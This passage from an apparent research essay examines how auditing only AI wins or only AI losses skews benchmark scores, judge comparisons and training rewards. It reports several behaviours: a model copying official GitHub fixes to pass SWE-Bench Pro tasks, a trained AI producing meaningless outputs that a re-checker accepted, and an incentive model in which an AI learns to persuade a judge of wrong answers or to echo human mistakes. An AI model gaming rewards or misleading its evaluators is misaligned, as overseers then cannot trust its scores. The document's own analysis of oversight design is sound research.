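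About 44% of the models' attempts failed the tests. If maintainers would have merged 19% of those, the maintainers' scores for the models would rise by about 12 points after scaling, half of the 24-point gap METR reports between the tests' scores and the maintainers'. There is good evidence that the test pass rate overstates how many patches a project would accept, but the size of the gap depends on failed patches that almost nobody reviewed.

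### A random sample of attempts

Datacurve, which has its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, checked both passes and failures. In May 2026 it drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro and had ten AI configurations attempt each task three times, for a total of 900 attempts. An AI judge then decided whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve's summary gives 8% and 25%.

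It matters what these are percentages of. VentureBeat's wording suggests that 8.5% of the wrong patches passed and 24% of the correct ones failed. Datacurve's phrase, "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", could also mean shares of all attempts, in which case the tests misjudged about a third of everything they graded. The table works out both readings for a set of attempts of which half passed:

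| Reading of 8.5% and 24% | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | All wrong grades | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of wrong and of correct patches | 3.3% | 14.8% | 18.0% | 61.5% |
| Shares of all attempts | 8.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% | 65.5% |

The second reading gives nearly twice as many wrong grades as the first, but the true score differs by only 4 points and is well above the measured 50% in both cases. On the first reading, the tests underrate any system that passes more than about 26% of tasks. Datacurve chose tasks at random and checked both passes and failures, so its audit can support a claim about the direction of the overall error, unlike OpenAI's audit of failures or the audits of passes.

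The exact figures are less certain. All 30 attempts at a task face the same tests, so one unfair test can make up to 30 grades wrong, and the sample is closer to 30 independent cases than to 900. The grades also depend on a single AI judge. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the outcome, and its own benchmark had error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% under the same procedure.

### From flagged tasks to the whole benchmark

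OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Reviewers looked only at those tasks. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

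This estimate treats all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, so 200 or 249 is the minimum number of broken tasks if the reviewers judged the flagged ones correctly. Unlike OpenAI's first audit, this one also counted tests that were too weak. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the AI agents in 4.1%. "Broken" therefore covers errors in both directions, so the 30% figure does not show whether scores are too high or too low.

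A model can still pass some broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of it. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, that minimum rises to 14%. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that weak tests failed to catch. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail missing from the instructions.

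Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired 391 and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark and more than twice OpenAI's estimate. Most of the difference comes from a broader definition of a defect. In 247 of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or its environment. Some tasks failed a correct patch because of an unrelated error in the same test file. Counting only unstated requirements, contradictory instructions and weak tests, which are roughly OpenAI's categories, leaves 190 tasks, or 26%. That is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams may have flagged different tasks.

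In the same project, Dan and colleagues first ran two AI-assisted audits. One compared the instructions with the tests and the human fix, and flagged 161 tasks. The other started from failed attempts by four AI configurations and flagged 54 tasks, including 15 that the first audit had also flagged. Auditing only the failures would have found about a quarter of the 200 suspicious tasks.

In a final pass over the whole benchmark, the team edited another 340 tasks, 323 of which neither audit had flagged. Most of these edits concerned the grading files, but 94 added a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions had omitted. Those 94 tasks are two thirds of all the tasks with this defect. Some of the additions may have been harmless clarifications, since most were short.

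To confirm a repair prompted by a flag, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new instructions alone, without having seen the original task or the human fix. The repairs clearly removed some unfair failures. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every AI configuration had failed 18 before the repair, and all of the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the new version.

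Dan and colleagues also found passes that a review of the patch alone would not overturn, because the patch was correct but copied. One leading model had copied the official fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects, in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. To catch this, an auditor has to look at how the AI arrived at its patch, or run the task again without the leak. When another team blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

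### Checking the answer key with several models

Auditors of benchmarks with a fixed answer key also have to choose which cases to check. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions on which at least one of their models gave an answer that differed from the key, so scores on their cleaned-up benchmarks may still be too high.

Comparisons between the models are more reliable. If two models give different answers to a question, at least one of them disagrees with the key, so the researchers will have inspected that question. If the inspectors were right, the accuracy gap between any two of these models is therefore correct, even though neither model's own accuracy is certain.

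Correcting a benchmark's answer key allows a fair comparison of models only if every model's answers help determine which questions the auditors inspect. If the auditors review only the questions one model failed, corrections can only raise that model's score, while a rival that matched the old, faulty key loses a point. On the four physics benchmarks where Ansari and colleagues' experts reviewed only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, the corrected keys are more accurate than the old ones but not a neutral basis for comparing GPT-5.6-Sol with other models.

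A random sample avoids both problems. To build MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024) drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and had people check all 5,700. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Models' answers didn't affect which questions were selected, so the estimate covers faulty questions whether or not models match the answer key. The drawback is that the reviewers spent most of their time on sound questions.

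The risk of not auditing agreements depends on the kind of answer. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations. Several answers they had first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found mistakes in the human solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong formula by chance, so an answer that matches the human solution is probably correct. But on a question with four options, a model can easily match a faulty key by guessing.

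### Checking disagreements in both directions

Some teams have compared two judges by checking cases where they disagree, regardless of which judge the default verdict favours. In an early example, *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) compared paid human raters with SAFE, a Google DeepMind program that uses web searches to check individual claims in long AI-written answers. SAFE and the raters agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76 and the raters right in 19.

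From these figures, SAFE's lead in accuracy over the raters is 28% of 57 percentage points, or about 16 points, with a margin of error of around 4. This is a fair estimate if the researchers judged the disagreements correctly, because the sample included disagreements of every kind. SAFE's own accuracy is about 93% if every claim on which it and the raters agreed was rated correctly, and lower if they shared any errors.

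*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for two AI judges. It compared JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns only a verdict and a probability, with the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. At least one judge contradicted the existing label on 163 of the 990 items. A team member reviewed all 163, along with 20 other items as a control, without seeing the labels or the judges' answers.

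Because each item had two possible verdicts, the 163 include every case where the judges disagreed with each other. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between two answers, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disagreements and with JEV in one. The reviewer could not decide the other 11. The review widened GPT-6's lead from 14.6 points to 16.

On HaluEval, where the judges decide whether a text supports an answer, the review changed the winner. The table shows the errors of each judge on 240 answers:

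| | JEV's errors | GPT-6's errors |
|---|---|---|
| According to the original labels | 30 | 32 |
| After the human review | 10 | 4 |

Both judges contradicted the label on 26 of these answers, and the evidence did not support 24 of those labels. Correcting them removed 24 errors from each judge's count, so the order changed because of the ten answers on which the judges disagreed. The original labels agreed with JEV on six of the ten, but the reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on eight. Apart from any controls, nobody checked the 204 answers on which both judges matched the label. Any wrong label there would add an error to both counts, so the true counts may be higher than 10 and 4, but the difference would still be six.

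## Errors and leanings of the adjudicator

GPT-6 Astra's lead over JEV on HaluEval depends on one reviewer's verdicts. If the reviewer was wrong about three of the eight disagreements they decided for GPT-6 and right about the rest, the two judges tied. The calculations so far mostly assume the adjudicator is always right, but an adjudicator's mistakes can favour one side. A one-directional audit adds to the problem, because an adjudicator who knows that every case is a suspected AI error can guess which answer the auditor expects.

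### The formula for an imperfect adjudicator

Suppose an adjudicator settles a set of yes-or-no disagreements. Let θ be the share in which the AI is right, and r the share in which the adjudicator sides with the AI. The adjudicator's sensitivity, s, is the chance of siding with the AI when it is right. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance of siding with the AI when it is wrong. Then:

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

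The auditor observes r but wants to know θ. Solving for θ gives:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

In the earlier constructed example, the AI is right in 90 of the 150 disagreements, so θ is 60%. An adjudicator with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% sides with the AI in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of them, or 87 cases. The AI then appears to lead by 24 cases instead of 30. The correction recovers the true share: (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60. The table adds two adjudicators who each lean to one side. All four adjudicators in the table check every AI win and every AI loss.

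| Adjudicator | s | α | Sides with the AI (r) | AI's apparent lead, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0% | 60% | +30 |
| Errs equally in both directions | 90% | 10% | 58% | +24 |
| Leans towards the AI | 95% | 30% | 69% | +57 |
| Leans towards the human | 70% | 5% | 44% | −18 |

On average, an adjudicator who errs equally in both directions makes the measured lead smaller but doesn't reverse it, as long as they are right more often than not. Leaning towards one side is more harmful because it can reverse the lead. The adjudicator who leans towards the human is right in 80% of the disagreements, yet puts the AI 18 cases behind when it is really 30 ahead.

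Even a small adjudicator error rate matters when the default verdict is nearly always right. Suppose an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time reviews 1,000 disagreements that were decided in the AI's favor, 20 of them wrongly. The adjudicator overturns 19 of the 20 wrong verdicts, but also 49 of the 980 correct ones, so nearly three quarters of the 68 reversals are mistakes. In a one-directional audit, all of these mistakes count against the same side.

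The correction works only if s and α differ. Choi and colleagues call s − α the discrimination gap. The correction divides any error in r by this gap, so a gap of 0.25 makes the error four times as large. An adjudicator can be highly accurate and still have a small gap. In their tests on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right 80.5% of the time but have a gap of zero. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but measuring its error rates well enough would take about four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. Only six of the 56 pairings of a judge with another model would have saved any human labels.

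The adjudicator's error rates must also be measured on the same kind of case they are used to correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge had a discrimination gap of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

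An adjudicator's error rates on AI wins may not hold for AI losses, so an auditor who measures them in one direction can't safely use them to correct results in the other.

### Adjudicators who share one side's mistakes

An adjudicator who finds the same cases difficult as the AI does, and gets them wrong in the same way, will often side with the AI when it is wrong, which raises α without lowering s. Auditing both directions doesn't remove this bias, because the adjudicator upholds wrong AI answers among the AI's wins and overturns correct human answers among the AI's losses. Both mistakes increase the AI's apparent lead. An adjudicator who shares the human's mistakes has the opposite effect.

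*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when language models judged one another by comparing answers. Each judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company or model family, because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

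Medical tests have the same problem, as the comparison of culture with the DNA tests for chlamydia showed. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) reanalysed a trial of a rapid COVID-19 test. The rapid test had missed 15.4% of the infections found by PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. But PCR misses infections too. If PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of all infections. The upper figure applies if the rapid test missed every infection that PCR missed (10% + 0.154 × 90%).

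### AI assistance measured against two sets of labels

An AI can also look more useful than it is if the answer key comes from the same source as its training labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI's help and once without, at least four weeks apart. The X-rays and answer key came from a public collection, and the AI had been trained on other images and labels from it. In the AI session, students gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, then gave a final diagnosis.

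According to the collection's labels, seeing the AI's answer changed 184 diagnoses from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, a gain in accuracy of 4.9 percentage points. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images independently, without seeing the labels or anyone's answers, and discussed their disagreements. They judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. On the 27 unambiguous images, seeing the AI's answer corrected 61 diagnoses and made 40 wrong, a gain of 1.5 points.

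Most of the drop from 4.9 to 1.5 points comes from leaving out the 23 indeterminate images. On the remaining 27 images, the gain was 2.5 points by the collection's labels, so the panel's new labels account for only one point of the drop. The AI appeared to help more on the indeterminate images, where the panel could not determine the right answer, with a gain of 7.7 points by the collection's labels.

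Baltay and colleagues found no evidence that the AI shared the collection's mistakes on these images. The AI agreed with the collection's label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 18 of the other 22. It is also unclear whether the panel's labels were better than the collection's. Before their discussion, the three readers' agreement on the five-grade scale was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance and 1 perfect agreement).

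### How the setting influences the adjudicator

Adjudicators can also lean because of what they have been shown or told. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without paying enough attention to evidence against it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers correct a wrong mark less often when they think an AI gave it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or an AI, and asked the teachers what mark the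 work deserved.

| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have an error of 3 points. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI left more of the error in place. Goulas and colleagues put the increase at 22%, based on the adjusted difference, while the plain averages differ by 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the AI label made no clear difference. The interval for that estimate is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but the difference between the two effects was significant when both groups were analysed together.

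In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou offers an explanation: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is only suggestive, because teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own marks. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who tested these teachers only on lenient marks could have concluded that the AI label was harmless.

Giving adjudicators time to investigate may not be enough. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research raised their confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many treated finding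 no contrary evidence as support for the answer. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer. They were not experts in these subjects, so specialists might do better.

The effort needed to reject an answer can also affect the adjudicator's decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This half rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the other half's. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People with a more negative view of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more correct figures.

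Instructions can make an adjudicator suspicious of the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those not warned. Professionals can also lean against an AI without any warning. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

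These experiments show that an auditor can't assume the adjudicator is neutral, or even predict which way the adjudicator will lean. None of them compared a one-directional audit with a mixed one, so we can't tell from them how much knowing the direction would shift an adjudicator's verdicts.

### Blinded checks of suspected AI errors

Some auditors hide the status of each case from the adjudicator. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this in *One note in three*, a study of three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. AI models searched 565 notes for errors, and a panel of other AI calls tried to refute each of the 5,898 most important candidates. The panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

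Two clinicians then checked samples of these findings. Fox and colleagues mixed in foils, suspected errors that the panel had rated important but had not confirmed, so that the clinicians could not assume the panel had confirmed every item.

| Adjudicator | Confirmed findings judged genuine | Foils judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and co-author | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

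The clinicians checked 33 of the 618 findings and rejected only one of the 46 items they saw. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that either nearly all the items were real errors or the clinicians tended to accept whatever they were asked to check. A clinician who accepted every real error and nine out of ten false findings would uphold 95% of the findings even if only half were real.

The foils hid which items the panel had confirmed, but they couldn't be used to measure the adjudicator's false-positive rate because nobody knew whether the foils were false. Because the panel was told to refute a suspected error whenever it could defend doing so, it probably rejected some real ones.

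The panel's instructions greatly affected the confirmation rate. Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review 1,295 of the candidates twice. It confirmed 9.3% when told to refute a candidate if doing so was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A different model with the strict instructions confirmed 17.8%, so the wording mattered much more than the choice between these two models. An auditor who asks an adjudicator to "look for AI mistakes" may therefore get a very different result from one who asks which answer is right.

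### Designing a fair adjudication

Adjudicators should not know which answer came from the AI or which one stands by default. Removing the AI label would have eliminated its effect on the Greek teachers, but they would still have seen the proposed mark. It is therefore better for adjudicators to answer the question themselves before seeing either answer, as the auditors of brain scans at the British company did. If they have to compare two answers, whoever runs the audit can remove the names and randomise the order, though the style of a written answer may still reveal its source.

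Hiding the source helps little if every case is an AI loss, because the adjudicator may know this or work it out after a few cases. The auditor should therefore mix AI wins, AI losses and agreements, including cases with positive and negative answers from each side. The wins and agreements should make up a substantial share of the cases. In Li and colleagues' review of JEV and GPT-6, only 20 of the 183 items were controls, so a reviewer who knew the design could have assumed that any given label was probably in dispute.

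The auditor can measure the adjudicator's errors using cases with known answers. To estimate s and α separately for wins and losses, the auditor needs cases in each group where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. The answers can come from a biopsy, long follow-up or errors the auditor has planted. A few such cases give only a rough check. An adjudicator who correctly rejects all 20 known AI errors could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. The known cases should also be as difficult as the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of the figures with a simple typing error, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's rules.

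A second adjudicator helps if the two work separately and tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they agree in 82% of cases, and about 1% of those shared verdicts are wrong. The remaining 18% can go to a third adjudicator. If the second always makes the same mistakes as the first, they agree every time and are wrong in 10% of cases.

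AI adjudicators are often far from independent of one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items and found that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that more accurate judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. The best combination it tested mixed leading commercial models with models whose weights can be downloaded. Adjudicators should also be independent of both sides they judge, which is why the FDA sees no value in repeating one of the original tests.

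Some cases will remain undecided even after a careful review. The auditor can report the result under each possible answer instead of forcing a verdict. Baltay and colleagues did this by counting all 23 indeterminate X-rays first as healthy and then as arthritic. The AI's benefit was not statistically significant either way.

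## One-directional spot checks in AI training and oversight

Even a careful adjudicator can settle only cases that people can judge. AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research summaries that are too difficult or too numerous for people to check fully. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes it as the problem of giving effective human feedback to AI models that may be more capable than people.

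AI models learn from this feedback. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A wrong rating can therefore change how the AI behaves, as well as distort estimates of its accuracy. Checking every rating would cost too much, so somebody has to decide which ones to check. *READY or Not* (2026) credits research on scalable oversight with the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget.

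### Critics, debate and assisted rating

A critic is an AI model that points out errors in another model's answer to help a person judge it better. OpenAI trained an early example, CriticGPT, mainly on programs into which paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced human reviewers did, but it also reported more problems that did not exist.

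The team then ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called "flawless". Whenever the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

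These two percentages probably have different denominators. The 24% appears to be a share of the answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% seems to be a share of all "flawless" answers. If the critic reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would also be 6% of the total. The comparison suggests that the critic was good at choosing which answers to re-check, though some reviewers may have just agreed with the critique they were shown. It doesn't show that a critic finds more errors overall than a second rater would.

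A "flawless" rating means the rater agreed with the AI, so this review searched for errors they shared. It was still one-directional because it could only lower ratings. An answer that the first rater had wrongly marked down stayed marked down.

In a debate, two AI models defend different answers before a judge, in the hope that the true answer is easier to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues score such methods by how much better an AI does when it tells the truth than when it deceives. But debate works only on disagreements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two AI consultants read each other's reasoning, list every conflict and state who has the stronger argument on each. If both make the same mistake, it doesn't appear on the list.

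In assisted rating, a person gives the verdict with an AI's help. The AI may supply evidence, suggest a rating or rate the easy cases by itself. The last arrangement requires a rule for which cases go to a person.

### Which cases people re-check

The usual rule is to send people the cases the AI is unsure about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this rule at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, each time searching the web and judging whether the sentence was accurate. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common verdict. If the confidence was 62% or less, the human raters' majority verdict replaced the AI's.

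Under this rule, people judged 280 sentences in place of the AI. They judged 71.3% of them correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found. People working alone scored only 80.6% on the full set, even by majority vote.

The published percentages also show where the remaining errors were:

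| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's errors | Errors after people rated the unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or less | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| Over 62% | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

More than half of the AI's errors were in sentences that no person would have re-checked. Jain and colleagues could count them because they had a reference label for every sentence. A company using the same rule without such labels would see only the 280 hard cases, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and would not learn how often it was right on the other 1,638.

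Other recent designs select cases similarly. *AI-Powered Annotation Pipelines for Stabilizing Large Language Models* (2025) sends people low-confidence cases, cases on which several models disagree, cases with potentially harmful errors, and subjective tasks. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model sorts labels written by a language model. People correct the labels that are probably wrong, while those that are very likely right go into the training data without a human check. If several models confidently make the same harmless-looking mistake, neither design has a rule that would send it to a person.

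There is no settled view on how to choose. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, still lists these as open questions: when a person should step in, which cases should come first and how to resolve disagreements.

### A simple incentive model

When audit results feed back into training, the choice of cases to audit also affects which answers the AI learns to give. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers.

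An AI sees a human's answer to a yes-or-no question and assigns probability p to the answer being wrong. It can agree with the human or give the opposite answer. If it disagrees, a judge gives the default verdict. The judge sides with the AI with probability a = 0.8 when the AI is right and b = 0.3 when it is wrong. Any audit always finds the truth and replaces the judge's verdict. The AI earns 1 point if the final verdict supports its answer and nothing otherwise.

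Suppose first that an auditor checks every agreement. Agreeing then earns 1 − p on average, because it pays only if the human is right. The reward for disagreeing depends on which disagreements the auditor checks:

| Disagreements audited | Average reward for disagreeing | The AI should disagree if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses | p | 0.50 |
| Wins only | ap | 1/(1 + a) = 0.56 |
| Losses only | p + b(1 − p) | (1 − b)/(2 − b) = 0.41 |
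| None | ap + b(1 − p) | (1 − b)/(1 + a − b) = 0.47 |

The AI should disagree whenever the human is more likely wrong than right, so the right threshold is a probability of 0.5. Auditing only the disagreements that the AI wins makes it too deferential, because it loses the reward for every wrong answer that the judge accepted but never recovers the reward for the fifth of its right answers that the judge rejected. If the AI estimates a probability of p = 0.52 that the human is wrong, disagreeing earns 0.42 and agreeing earns 0.48, so the AI agrees even though it estimates that the human is probably wrong.

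Auditing only the disagreements the AI loses makes it too ready to disagree. The audits restore the reward for every right answer the judge rejected, but the AI also keeps the reward for wrong answers the judge accepted. At p = 0.45, the AI earns 0.62 by disagreeing and only 0.55 by agreeing.

With these numbers, auditing no disagreements gives a better threshold than auditing them in only one direction. As with the accuracy gap, the judge's two kinds of error partly cancel out until an audit removes one of them. They would cancel completely if the judge were equally accurate in both cases (a = 1 − b).

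In this model, misleading the judge can raise the AI's reward under a loss-only audit but not under a win-only audit. A win-only audit catches every wrong answer that gets past the judge, so the chance of this happening, b, does not appear in the reward. A loss-only audit catches none of these answers, so if the AI learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers and raised b from 0.3 to 0.5, its threshold would fall from 0.41 to 0.33. This could easily happen in practice, since Recchia and colleagues found that people's confidence in a mostly reliable AI's answer rose even when the answer was wrong.

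If nobody audits agreements, agreeing always earns the full point, and disagreeing can never earn more, however the auditor treats disagreements. The AI's best policy is then to repeat the human's answer every time, including the human's mistakes. Auditing a few agreements helps only a little. If the auditor checks every disagreement but only a random one in ten agreements, the AI should disagree only when p is above 0.91.

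Always agreeing with the human is a far bigger problem than the shifted thresholds. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an AI with the right threshold is correct 75% of the time. The win-only threshold lowers this by 0.3 percentage points and the loss-only threshold by 0.8, because both affect only close calls. Always agreeing lowers it by 25 points. The assumption exaggerates the last figure because it implies that the human is wrong half the time, but the three would rank in the same order for most plausible humans.

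Training makes rewarded answers more common in a real AI, rather than having it calculate p and choose a policy. The theoretical model therefore shows the direction in which rewards push an AI, though the AI may not move all the way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a related form of training in which a model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. In one run, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, while the total reward kept rising. The model was agreeing with itself rather than with a person, but again nobody checked the answers that agreed.

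### Re-checking only rejected answers

Developers also train AI models with automatic checks instead of human ratings. For a maths problem, a program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward if they match. A rejected answer counts as a loss for the AI, and some developers now re-check only the rejected answers.

There is good reason to recheck answers that a verifier rejects. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct. The verifier had rejected these mostly because it failed to recognise a different language, format or notation. The team checked 200 of them by hand and found that the models had wrongly accepted one. Since an answer counted as correct only if both models accepted it, the true share may be higher.

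Wrong rejections slow down learning. Xu and colleagues studied a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt gets the same reward. Early in training, the verifier rejected every attempt on half of the problems, but only about 35% actually had no correct attempt. Their remedy is TinyV, a small language model that checks only rejected answers and can overturn the rejection. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased the time per training step by 6%.

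Rechecking only rejected answers suits rule-based verifiers because the answers they accept are already reliable. On maths problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. The danger is that the second check will accept wrong answers. Of the 226,000 rejected answers, about 139,000 seem to have been wrong. A re-checker that accepted 5% of those would grant about 7,000 undeserved rewards, which nobody would check again. Gupta and Joshi note that studies of such re-checkers rarely report how often they accept wrong answers.

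Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that this approach can help or backfire. When a small, general-purpose language model re-checked the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, the trained AI's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They then gave the re-checker extra training, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of test answers. After about 450 steps with this re-checker, the AI learned to produce certain meaningless outputs that the re-checker accepted. The reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell, and the AI's best score before the collapse was only 55.6.

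More data from the same training run would not have exposed the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and a complete training record that holds no other information about correctness. From that record, an observer could conclude that every rejected answer was wrong, but could not tell which accepted answers were right. Huang and colleagues detected the exploit by using a stronger model, GPT-4o, to grade samples of all answers, both accepted and rejected.

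Wrong acceptances are usually more harmful in training than wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with two unreliable verifiers that had the same discrimination gap, 0.3. A programming model scored 16.0 after training with the verifier that mostly made wrong rejections and 14.6 with the one that mostly made wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. Those errors were random. The damage is much worse if the AI can learn to trigger wrong acceptances, and occasional checks may then be too few. In a controlled study in their survey, using a fully reliable verifier on every tenth training step meant that progress was delayed rather than permanently stalled. Preventing a complete collapse required using it on every second step.

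### Reward models and wrong labels

A reward model can learn mistakes from the labels it trains on. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* tested for signs of this. Its screen for suspect labels compares the answers of 114 AI models, six of them reward models, and flags a label if stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match it. In one flagged pair of answers about business etiquette, the one labeled better claims that women are expected to lead meetings in Japan.

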